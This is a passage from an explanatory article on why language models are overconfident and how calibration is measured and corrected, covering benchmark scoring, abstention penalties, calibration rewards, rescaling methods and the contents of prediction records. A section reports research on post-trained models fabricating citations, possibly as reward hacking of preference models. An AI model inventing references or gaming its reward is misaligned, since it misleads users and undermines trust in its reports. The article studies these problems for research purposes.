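| Seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points | 0.261 | 22.2 points |

The effect varied greatly between models. On the seven-step scale, it was 46 points for the larger Qwen3 model but only 2.5 for the larger Llama. It also appeared, usually more weakly, on school mathematics, common misconceptions and MMLU questions without answer options.

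The remedy, based on the experiment, is to put the question and the model's answer into a new user message and ask how likely the answer is to be correct. A user or developer can do this without retraining the model or having access to its internals. The table's third column shows how much this lowered ECE on MMLU.

The benefit in ordinary use may be smaller. On MMLU, the researchers presented all four options in turn as the model's answer, so three quarters of the answers it rated were wrong, whereas a model's real answers on this test are right about 73% of the time. With so many wrong answers, anything that lowered confidence was likely to improve ECE. Confidence also fell for both right and wrong answers, so the remedy may do little for discrimination. Some overconfidence remains. Confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, but the average total was 198% to 315% when the answers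 appeared to be the model's own and still 135% to 243% when they came from the user.

The experiment shows that how an answer is presented affects a model's confidence, although the two prompts also differed slightly in wording ("your answer" against "the answer"). Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues hypothesize that a model treats the fact that it gave an answer as evidence that the answer is correct, since it would otherwise have given a different one. They did not repeat the test at successive stages of training, so it is unknown when this effect develops. It also can't explain all overconfidence, because the software agents described earlier were overconfident about other models' patches as well as their own.

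## Why does overconfidence persist after it has been measured?

Pretraining produces some errors even when the data is flawless, but developers can then measure those errors and train the model to make fewer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the errors persist partly because developers choose between models using scores that reward guessing.

### Benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know"

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability *c* of being right therefore earns *c* points on average by answering and nothing by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this scoring, whatever the model believes. If one answer on a finite list must be right, at least one has a probability above zero, and giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining. Even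 a random guess at someone's birthday has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards in 2025 and found that nine gave virtually no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests out of ten. Under its instructions, an unhelpful "I don't know" could score 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors could score 5 or 6, so a guess may still score better. The main measure on Humanity's Last Exam is accuracy, so a badly overconfident model can still rank first on it.

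A comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, shows the effect on rankings:

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

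When the prompt contains only the question, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gives almost four times as many wrong answers. When both models have to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly ahead, so o4-mini's lead came from guessing more often. o4-mini also had higher accuracy in an earlier run published by OpenAI, at 24% to 22%.

The table also shows that GPT-5-mini mostly declined questions it would have answered wrongly. Telling it to guess raised its rate of right answers by 5.8 percentage points and its rate of wrong answers by 55.9. Only about 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without that instruction.

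### Error penalties and the answering threshold

If a wrong answer loses *L* points, as in RiskEval, a model should answer only when its confidence is above L / (1 + L).

An ordinary benchmark has no penalty for wrong answers, so the confidence threshold for answering is zero. A penalty of 3 points per wrong answer raises the threshold to 75%. A model that is 60% confident should then abstain, because answering would earn 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points on average.

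Giving credit for abstaining creates the same incentive. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention 0.75, answering at 60% confidence earns 0.6 points on average, less than abstaining.

Error penalties are an old idea. The paper's preprint, also from OpenAI, lists exams that use or have used them, including the American SAT and GRE and India's engineering entrance exam. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should state its scoring rule, which they call an "open rubric". A model can't adjust to a penalty that isn't stated, and no single penalty suits every question, because an invented weight limit for a lift could be dangerous, unlike most invented meanings for an acronym.

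### Four models that knew the cost of a mistake

Kalai and colleagues tested open rubrics on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They used penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, expressed as credit for abstaining. To reduce errors, they also tried a simple check in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The table shows the average score per question without and with the check.

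| Model | No penalty, rule unstated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule unstated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

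The first column shows that the check lowers every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated rule, however, the check raises every score.

Much of this improvement doesn't depend on stating the rule. With a penalty of 1, the check helps even when the models aren't told about the penalty. With no penalty and a stated rule, the researchers used a different check, in which the model picks the better of its two answers and never abstains. The small gains in the second column therefore come from choosing between answers. Stating the rule does let a developer use one system for both kinds of scoring, because the system can use the rule to determine when to guess.

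With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. A model scores above zero with a penalty of 3 only if more than 75% of the answers it gives are right. A calibrated model that followed the rule would not score below zero on average, so these models were overconfident, failed to apply the rule, or both. In all cases but one, the models did abstain more as the penalty rose.

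### Do models follow a stated threshold?

In other experiments, models responded less to stated penalties. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested eleven leading models on questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, and told them they would lose between 1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. These results agree with RiskEval's. In both, the prompt stated only the penalty, whereas Kalai and colleagues also stated the threshold.

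Even when models abstain often, they may not be following the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested twelve versions of four small open models with the wording from Kalai and colleagues. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold.

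Moon also told the models how likely their answer was to be correct, so they didn't have to estimate this themselves. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models scored 0.04. So these models had trouble both judging their own answers and applying a threshold. They had at most 8 billion parameters, and the four larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested responded better to the same wording.

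### Can rewards teach a model when to abstain?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject the incentive explanation in *Incentives or Ontology?*. They argue that a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, only continues patterns in text and has no representation of what it knows. On this view, rewards could make it write "I don't know" more often but couldn't teach it when to do so. They conclude that only an external system that checks claims against known facts can eliminate false answers.

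OpenAI had already argued that a model can avoid false answers by abstaining, and that it can be easier for a model to detect its limits than to produce the right answer. For example, a model that can't read Māori can decline a question written in Māori.

The evidence shows that models have some usable information about their own knowledge. The answers that GPT-5-mini withheld were much less likely to be right than those it gave, and Kumaran and colleagues changed how often a model abstained by altering its internal confidence. The objection that models lack this information is still partly right, because no reward can teach a model to withhold only the wrong answer if its internal activity is the same for a right answer and a wrong one.

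Training experiments show both the power of incentives and this limit. Rewards for correct answers usually have the same flaw as benchmark scores. *TruthRL* (2025) explains that a reward that treats abstentions and wrong answers alike creates no incentive to abstain rather than guess. Mohamadi and colleagues instead gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer, and trained a separate model for each value of λ.

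On difficult mathematics problems, a model with 4 billion parameters trained without a penalty for wrong answers got 11.4% wrong and almost never abstained. When trained with a penalty of 10, it got 2.75% wrong and abstained on 34%. The share it got right fell from about 89% to 63%, a loss of roughly three right answers for every wrong one avoided. That trade is worthwhile if a mistake loses ten points, but not if it loses only one. If the model were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, it could avoid the same errors while withholding fewer right answers.

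Too large a penalty can stop the model from answering at all. In another of their experiments, on logic puzzles, a model trained with a penalty of 20 abstained on every puzzle. *KARL* (2026) explains how this can happen when training compares several responses to the same question. If every response is either wrong or an abstention, the abstentions always get higher rewards than the wrong answers. Once the model only abstains, all the rewards are equal and learning stops.

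In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) directly compared the two kinds of reward by training three models and testing each on two sets of factual questions. When the test penalised errors, models trained with a reward that also penalised errors did better in all six cases than those trained with a reward that treated errors and abstentions alike. But the models trained with the error penalty beat always abstaining in only one of the six cases, and only narrowly. Changing the reward prevented most of the losses from guessing without making the models much better at recognising which answers to give.

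Adjusting to a penalty stated in the prompt is harder than learning a fixed one. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model to handle different penalties, it adjusted in the right direction, but only weakly. Moon trained a model with 7 billion parameters on thresholds of 50% and 90%. It answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, a threshold it hadn't been trained on and where it should have answered more. At 75% it answered 1% of questions, but more than 93% once Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words". Training on four thresholds made its responses more consistent, but adding the same sentence still stopped it from abstaining.

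### Do leaderboards now penalise wrong answers?

OpenAI argues that adding a few tests of hallucination is not enough, because developers compete on the main scoreboards. One widely used scoreboard has changed. Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index combines nine tests, and Artificial Analysis now gives 10% of the weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucination:

contribution = 10 × accuracy + 5 × (1 − hallucination rate)

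The weight on avoiding hallucination fell from 6.25% in January 2026 (VentureBeat) to 4% by June (Artificial Analysis, 2026), while the weight on accuracy rose from 6.25% to 8%.

Even a 5% weight can discourage guessing on this test. The imaginary Model D from earlier gets 20 of 100 questions right, gets 30 wrong and declines the other 50, which earns it 5.1 of the 15 points available. If it guessed on ten of the declined questions, its score would fall to 4.9 with three right and rise to 5.2 with five right. The model should therefore answer only when its chance of being right is close to 50% or higher.

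The formula can also penalise right answers. Claude Fable 5.2 gets about 79% of the questions right and 12% wrong, for a contribution of 10.04. If it correctly answered one more question in every hundred instead of declining it, its contribution would fall to 10.00. Its hallucination rate would rise because the same number of wrong answers would be divided by a smaller total.

It is less clear that the index has changed how developers train models. bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took first place by three points in April 2026 with a hallucination rate of 86%, against 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. At the January weight, that difference would have lowered GPT-5.5's score by about three index points, which was not enough to drop it from first place.

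Since then, the rates for Google's models have fallen and those for Anthropic's have risen. Google's two leading models had rates of 88% and 85% in January, while its Gemini 4 models have a rate of 4% on the newer version of the test. Google could have trained its models to do well on the measure, but the questions also changed, and Google may have had other reasons to lower the rate. On the older version, Anthropic's rate rose from 58% for Claude Opus 4.5 in January to 73% for Claude Fable 5.1 in September. Neither change isolates the effect of the leaderboard.

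Error penalties also may not suit every benchmark. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model should never make up facts, but that attempts which might fail can be useful in programming. OpenAI, by contrast, proposed adding stated thresholds to SWE-bench. The right penalty depends on what happens to a faulty patch. If automatic tests reject it, the failed attempt does little harm, but if a person has to find the fault, the patch can be worse than no patch at all.

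### Missing feedback after deployment

Weather forecasters learn the next day whether it rained, but a chatbot's developer often never learns whether an answer was right, because the user may not check it or report back. Even when a user reports a mistake, the model doesn't change unless the developer uses the report in later training.

The evidence that this keeps models overconfident is indirect. Moon's experiments show how much known outcomes can help. Moon recalibrated a model's ratings of its own answers, using answers already graded as right or wrong, and then used the ratings to decide which answers to show. With a threshold of 75%, the score was lower than that of always abstaining after recalibration on 100 graded answers, higher after 200, and slightly higher still after 2,540.

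Outcomes from a different set of questions were a poor substitute. When Moon recalibrated the twelve small models' ratings using general trivia and applied the correction to questions that included many obscure facts, the average score at the same threshold was worse than always abstaining. A correction based only on benchmark results could fail in the same way on real users' questions. These experiments show that outcomes help correct confidence, but they don't measure how much of the overconfidence in deployed systems comes from a lack of outcomes.

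Feedback can also be missing during training, when the people or models rating a response don't check whether it is true. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) studied invented references, which look as convincing as real ones until someone looks them up. The fabrication rate rose from 4.8% in pretrained models to 56.7% in post-trained ones.

Naboulsi then trained a preference model that was given only surface features of the citations, such as their number, and not whether they existed. It preferred the post-trained models' output 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations. This shows how unchecked ratings could reward fabrication, but not that they caused it, because models that had only learned to follow requests for sources might also invent them. Naboulsi concludes that rewards are "possibly, but not proven" to be the cause.

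### Do users prefer confident answers?

Developers may also have a commercial reason to leave overconfidence in place, because customers might prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate responses for training often have this preference, which fits the reward models' bias against hedging.

However, raters compare two responses for a few minutes and usually face no consequences if the one they choose is wrong, whereas a customer who acts on a wrong answer may come to value hedging more. Kalai and colleagues say that reducing hallucination often lowers accuracy, which discourages adoption, but their experiment measured benchmark scores, not customers' choices.

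Users may also prefer an answer to no answer without preferring a confident tone. GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the SimpleQA questions, and a user who can check an answer in seconds could reasonably prefer a model that always guesses. That user could still want the model to label its guesses as guesses.

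## Can overconfidence be corrected?

Developers can remove most of a model's overconfidence on questions like those they used to make the correction. On other questions the improvement is smaller, and some corrections make calibration worse.

### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

Recalibration changes a model's confidence without changing the model. The developer collects past predictions with their confidence and outcomes, then fits a rule that converts the original confidence into one that better matches the outcomes. The developer then tests the rule on predictions not used to fit it, because almost any rule looks good on the data it was fitted to. If the rule passes, the developer applies it to each new confidence score before anyone uses the score.

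Temperature scaling is a rule with one adjustable number, the temperature *T*. A language model calculates a raw score zⱼ for each possible answer *j* and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides the scores by *T* before the conversion:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ/T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ/T)

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more equal, which lowers the model's confidence in its favourite answer. For a single stated confidence *c*, the equivalent formula is

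c′ = c^(1/T) / (c^(1/T) + (1 − c)^(1/T))

Temperature scaling with a temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds. A confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and the square root is 3 to 1, so 90% becomes 75%. In the same way, 99% becomes 91% and 60% becomes 55%.

The second formula can't move a confidence from one side of 50% to the other, which is a serious limitation on hard tasks. After an ordinary review, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its patches a mean 73% chance of working, but only 35% worked. No temperature can lower 73% to 35%. Platt scaling can, because it has a second adjustable number that shifts every confidence up or down:

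c′ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × logit(c))))

This equation is a rearranged form of the one Le fitted to market prices. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 1/T, it is the same as temperature scaling. With *a* = −1.1 and *b* = 0.5, it turns 90% into 50%. The developer chooses the values of *a* and *b* that give the best log score on the past predictions.

### Why rescaling does not improve discrimination

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. A rule that always converts a higher confidence into a higher result, as Platt scaling does when *b* is positive, keeps that order and so leaves AUROC unchanged.

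As a small exception, temperature scaling can change how answers to different questions rank by confidence when there are more than two options. Suppose a model gives 55% to its favourite option on one question and 15% to each of three others, and on a second question splits its probability evenly between two options. At a temperature of 2, the first confidence falls to 39% while the second stays at 50%, so the second answer now ranks higher.

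*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) fitted Platt scaling to forecasts on 1,917 Metaculus and Polymarket questions that settled between April and July 2025, and tested it on 1,614 that settled later. Claude Sonnet 4's ECE fell from 0.104 to 0.034 and its Brier score from 0.146 to 0.129, but its AUROC stayed at 0.723.

Better discrimination requires information that the confidence score does not contain. Dai and colleagues also used outcomes and human forecasts to train a 1-billion-parameter language model that takes each question and its original forecast and produces a corrected probability. This correction raised the AUROC of Sonnet's forecasts to 0.742.

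### Recalibrated forecasting bots

Platt scaling improved the Brier scores of bots in Metaculus tournaments by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions, according to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, an overview Metaculus published in May 2026. The overview attributes these figures to a calibration analysis of two quarterly tournaments. Wilson and Bash report that Metaculus introduced multiple-choice questions in the first quarter of 2025, when 34 bot makers competed on 424 questions, so the analysis probably covers the first two tournaments of that year. The article list on Metaculus' site has no separate post about the analysis.

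The overview gives the size of the improvement but not the scores before and after, or whether the test questions were separate from those used for fitting. It also leaves out whether Platt scaling made the forecasts more or less extreme. The figure of 0.016 is therefore evidence that the bots were miscalibrated, but not that they were overconfident.

*AIA Forecaster* corrects for underconfidence instead of overconfidence. It found that language models hedge, for example by forecasting 60% when 85% would be warranted. To make the forecasts more extreme, it used Platt scaling with *a* = 0 and *b* = √3, which turns 60% into 67% and 80% into 92%. On one set of ForecastBench questions, this improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. The paper took √3 from earlier research instead of fitting it to the benchmark, so the improvement does not come from overfitting.

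They suggest that training on human ratings causes the hedging, but averaging could also explain much of it. Each forecast they corrected was the mean of ten runs. When runs rely on different evidence, their mean tends to be too close to 50% even if each run is calibrated, because no single run has all the evidence. The superforecasters had no such training, yet their combined forecasts also scored best with a *b* of 1.72, almost exactly √3. The forecasts in Dai and colleagues' study came from single runs and were overconfident.

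### Rewards for honest confidence

Developers can also train a model to state calibrated confidence in the first place. *Beyond Binary Rewards* introduced a method called RLCR, which subtracts a Brier penalty from the usual reward for a right answer:

reward = y − (c − y)²

Here *y* is the outcome, 1 or 0, and *c* is the stated confidence. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

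p − [(c − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (c − p)²

The second term is zero when the model states *p* as its confidence, so stating *p* gives the highest average score. The remaining p² is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the model also scores highest by giving the answer most likely to be right. If *p* is 0.6, stating 60% scores 0.36 on average, while stating 95% scores only 0.24.

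Without the reward for a right answer, the model could avoid any penalty by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. The log score has the same problem even with that reward. A model that reports 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time would earn 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, but it would earn zero by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

The proof identifies the best policy but does not guarantee that training will find it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore recommends checking the trained model's calibration on separate data.

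The researchers trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model had good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other sets of questions on trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Model | Accuracy, similar questions | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other sets | ECE | AUROC |
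|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary reward, confidence from a second trained model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR almost eliminated calibration error on questions similar to those it was trained on, with little loss of accuracy. It also improved discrimination, which rescaling can't do. On the other question sets, its calibration error was less than half that of ordinary training, but an ECE of 0.21 is still large.

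The method makes responses longer because the model writes an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Responses averaged 249 tokens on similar questions, against 92 with the ordinary reward. Leaving out the analysis cut the average to 113 tokens and raised ECE to 0.09. Asking the model trained with the ordinary reward for the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

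### Confidence that hardly moves in training

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that the model states. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* found that three recent open models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. The paper proves that the training signal for any confidence value shrinks proportionally as the model states that value less often. A model that nearly always states 95% therefore has little chance to learn that 40% would have received a higher reward.

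When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not improve. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes an even less successful attempt with a similar reward. Over 437 training steps, mean confidence stayed between 91% and 93% while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The researchers had done little tuning on these runs, so they are weak evidence against the method.

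*On the Pitfalls* proposes a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer is scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong. An answer's target confidence is the average of its own score and the share of the 50 answers that were right. If 60% were right, the target is 80% for the right answers and 30% for the wrong ones. The researchers then balance the training examples so that low targets are as common as high ones.

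Starting RLCR from this fine-tuned model reduced ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics, the subject of the training data, and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other subjects. Accuracy rose slightly. Starting from the fine-tuned model also helped four other calibration methods, but ECE on other subjects was still between 0.17 and 0.19 for all five.

Other successors to RLCR change the source of the confidence or the reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence the model states during its reasoning, and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) replaces the stated number with a trained readout. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) warns that some recent rewards are not proper scoring rules, so they don't necessarily favour honest confidence.

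Training can make a badly overconfident model better calibrated even when the reward's target differs from accuracy. In *From Sampling to Cognition* (2026), Li, He and colleagues rewarded models for stating a confidence close to a target based on ten sampled answers. If all ten are the same wrong answer, the target is 25% rather than zero, because the researchers want stated confidence to reflect firm false beliefs as well. Average ECE on six question sets, four of them not used in training, still fell from 0.254 to 0.064, and AUROC rose from 0.565 to 0.673.

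### Considering alternative answers

People become less overconfident when they consider other possible answers before deciding. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) tested this on nine language models by adding four options to factual questions, one right and three plausible but wrong. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.450 to 0.037. Prompts that tell an agent to look for bugs use a similar idea.

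However, the options included the right answer, and GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 35% to 73%. GPT-4-turbo's accuracy rose from 20% to 65%, while its ECE fell from 0.612 to 0.165. If nearly all of that error was overconfidence, its mean confidence was about 82% with and without the options, so they made the task easier without noticeably lowering the model's confidence. On a much easier trivia set, the options slightly increased both models' ECE.

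In ordinary use, nobody can add the right answer to the list, so the model has to come up with alternatives itself. A developer can then ask for its confidence in each answer, including its original one, and divide each figure by the total. If a model gives 90% to its own answer and 60% to each of two incompatible alternatives, the total is 210% and the corrected confidence in its own answer is 43%. This works only if at most one answer can be right and the list includes all the serious candidates. RLCR brought such totals close to 100% on questions like those in training, but totals on other tasks were still above 100%.

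### Averaging repeated forecasts

Averaging several forecasts of the same event removes some of the random variation between runs. The improvement follows from an identity:

Brier score of the average forecast = average Brier score of the runs − variance of the runs' forecasts

In *AIA Forecaster*, averaging ten runs improved the Brier score from 0.1182 to 0.1140. This improvement equals the average variance of the forecasts for each question, so forecasts typically differed from their mean by about 6 percentage points. Ten runs cost about ten times as much as one, and most of the improvement came from the first five.

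Averaging can also improve discrimination. In Dai and colleagues' study, averaging ten forecasts from Qwen3-32B raised AUROC from 0.661 to 0.700. ECE fell only from 0.111 to 0.097, because averaging can't remove an error that all the runs share.

More elaborate ways of combining forecasts did not always beat a plain average. When a language model picked the best of the AIA system's ten forecasts, the Brier score was 0.1191, worse than averaging them. An agent that identified disagreements between the forecasts and searched for facts to settle them scored 0.1125.

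### Do corrections survive new questions and new models?

A correction fitted to one set of questions can fail on another. Dai and colleagues fitted corrections to Metaculus and Polymarket questions, then applied them to 3,208 Kalshi questions. The table shows the results for Qwen3-32B. Isotonic regression fits a series of rising steps instead of a smooth curve.

| Correction | ECE, Metaculus and Polymarket | ECE, Kalshi | AUROC, Kalshi |
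|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.111 | 0.097 | 0.651 |
| Platt scaling | 0.079 | 0.148 | 0.651 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.040 | 0.141 | 0.651 |
| Small model that reads the question | 0.046 | 0.059 | 0.658 |

Both rules that used only the original forecast made calibration on Kalshi worse than no correction. The Kalshi questions were harder. The uncorrected model's forecasts were on the right side of 50% for 61% of them, compared with 80% of the other questions. The small model still helped, probably because it could adjust its correction to each question.

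In *AIA Forecaster*, Platt scaling improved the Brier score by 0.0069 when fitted to other questions from the same benchmark, and by about half as much, 0.0036, when fitted to a different benchmark. Isotonic regression did worse, with its improvement falling from 0.0043 to 0.0006. It can fit more complicated patterns than Platt scaling, including accidental ones that don't recur in new data.

Recalibration works better on harder questions if a model's confidence falls with difficulty, even if it falls too little. On LifeEval, for example, Platt scaling with *a* = −0.8 and *b* = 2.3 would bring the models' average confidence within a percentage point of the right value on both the hardest and the easiest questions. But Claude Haiku 3 was about 80% confident at every level of difficulty, so no rule that uses only its confidence could distinguish its hard questions from its easy ones.

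The evidence on whether a correction still works after a model is updated is indirect. Dai and colleagues also tested a version of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had further trained to forecast. Its ECE was 0.046 without any correction, less than half that of the original model, so a rule fitted to the original could easily overcorrect it. Even Platt scaling fitted to the new version's own forecasts raised its ECE to 0.061. If a developer keeps using a temperature of 2 after an update has fixed the overconfidence, the correction will lower an accurate 90% confidence to 75%. The developer therefore needs outcomes from the new version to check whether the old correction still helps.

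## What must a record of predictions and outcomes contain?

A calibration corpus is a collection of predictions, each with its confidence and outcome, that researchers and developers use to measure or correct calibration. The simplest version has one row per prediction and two columns, for the confidence cᵢ and the outcome yᵢ. Those columns are enough to calculate ECE, the Brier score or AUROC, but not to tell whether the rows come from two models, whether the answer key was faulty, or whether someone left out the failures.

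The record must include the traceable history of each outcome label, or its "outcome lineage": the event or test it came from, who or what judged it and when, and any later changes. "Outcome lineage" is a descriptive term, not an established standard, though several standards cover parts of it.

### Model version, settings and tools

The model that answers a request may not be the one the request named. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The researchers had used Gemini 3.5 Flash to help select questions, but Google retired it before the tests began, and requests for it went to Gemini 3.6 Flash. They left Gemini 3.5 Flash out of their results. A log that kept only the requested name would have credited Gemini 3.6 Flash's answers to Gemini 3.5 Flash.

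The record must also include the model's settings and the software that ran the test, because both can change the score. On the strictest measure in that test, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% at high reasoning effort and 63.1% at low effort, so a confidence level that is accurate at one setting would be about 17 points off at the other. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one Llama model has published MMLU scores of 63.7% and 48.8% because the two evaluations used different software.

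A record for an agent must also list its tools. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, with and without web search. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 with search and 46 without, while GLM 5.3 solved 21 with search and 26 without. Each agent made only one run under each condition, so chance may explain these differences. The record should include the full prompt too, because changing the prompt can turn underconfidence into overconfidence about the same answers.

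### Time stamps and settlement rules

The record must show that the system gave each confidence estimate before anyone knew the outcome. Otherwise a developer could include, even by accident, estimates made after the test results came in.

A record should include the exact time of each prediction, even when the predictions are honest, because late ones are easier. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and many American hospitals use a model from the software company Epic to predict it. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the model in nine hospitals, scoring each patient every 15 minutes and storing the scores without showing them to doctors. Under one definition of sepsis, the model's AUROC was 0.89. It fell to 0.75 when the researchers counted only scores from before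 the first order for a lactic acid test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. Without time stamps, nobody could tell how much of the model's performance depended on scores recorded after doctors may already have suspected sepsis.

The study also shows why a record needs a settlement rule. The researchers compared the same predictions with three common definitions of sepsis, which medical researchers, hospital quality programmes and public health agencies use for different purposes:

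| Definition | Main use | Hospital visits with sepsis | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| SEP-1 | Quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.07 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.06 |

A forecast whose average matched the sepsis rate under Sepsis-3 would average about two and a half times the rate under SEP-1. The model discriminated best under SEP-1 but had its lowest ECE under Sepsis-3, so which definition favours it depends on the measure. None of the ECE values is good. The model's scores are not meant as probabilities, and forecasting zero for every patient would have given an ECE of at most 0.029.

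"The patch works" could mean that the patch passes the existing tests, that the project's maintainers accept it, or that nobody reports a related bug within a month. A developer who defines "works" after seeing the results can choose the most flattering definition, so the record needs a definition dated before the outcome.

### Answers first marked wrong

Even a clear rule can produce a wrong label. Chandra and colleagues at first thought that GPT-6 Astra had made errors on several problems besides the one it actually failed. When they consulted the physicists who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' solutions. After the corrections, Astra's answers to those problems were all correct.

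If three of those mistaken labels had remained, Astra's measured accuracy would have been 92% instead of 98%. An accurate confidence of 98% would then have looked like six points of overconfidence.

Label errors distort calibration in a predictable direction. If *a* is the true share of right answers, *m* the share of right answers that the grader marks wrong, and *w* the share of wrong answers that it marks right, then

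measured share right = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)w

Suppose an answer key marks 5% of right answers wrong and 5% of wrong answers right. A model that is right 95% of the time will have a measured accuracy of 90.5%, so perfectly calibrated confidence will look 4.5 points too high. A model that is right 20% of the time will have a measured accuracy of 23%, so its calibrated confidence will look 3 points too low. For the stronger model, half of the answers marked wrong are in fact right. As models improve, a larger share of their apparent errors comes from the answer key.

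Rechecking only the answers marked wrong creates a bias, because it can raise measured accuracy but never lower it. If a model makes the same mistake as the reference solution, its answer is marked right and never rechecked. A balanced audit also rechecks a random sample of the answers marked right. After any correction to the key, the researcher should regrade every system that answered the question.

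The record needs an entry for the grader, with its version and error rate. *Humanity's First Exam* used another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, as the grader. Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models under test, audit the answers marked wrong. It flagged 3% of them, or about 0.3% of all attempts, as possibly right. This suggests that few correct answers were marked wrong, but the audit did not measure how often the grader accepted wrong answers, an error that hides overconfidence.

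Questions can be faulty too. After removing questions that people found too hard, Kelly and colleagues discarded 115 of the remaining 251 groups of questions for flaws such as ambiguous wording and wrong reference answers. In the physics test, the researchers found after the final runs that two problems did not fully specify their conventions, so they accepted every convention the agents had used. A record should keep the old label next to the new one, with the date and reason for the change, so readers can see how much the corrections altered the result.

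### One try or sixteen

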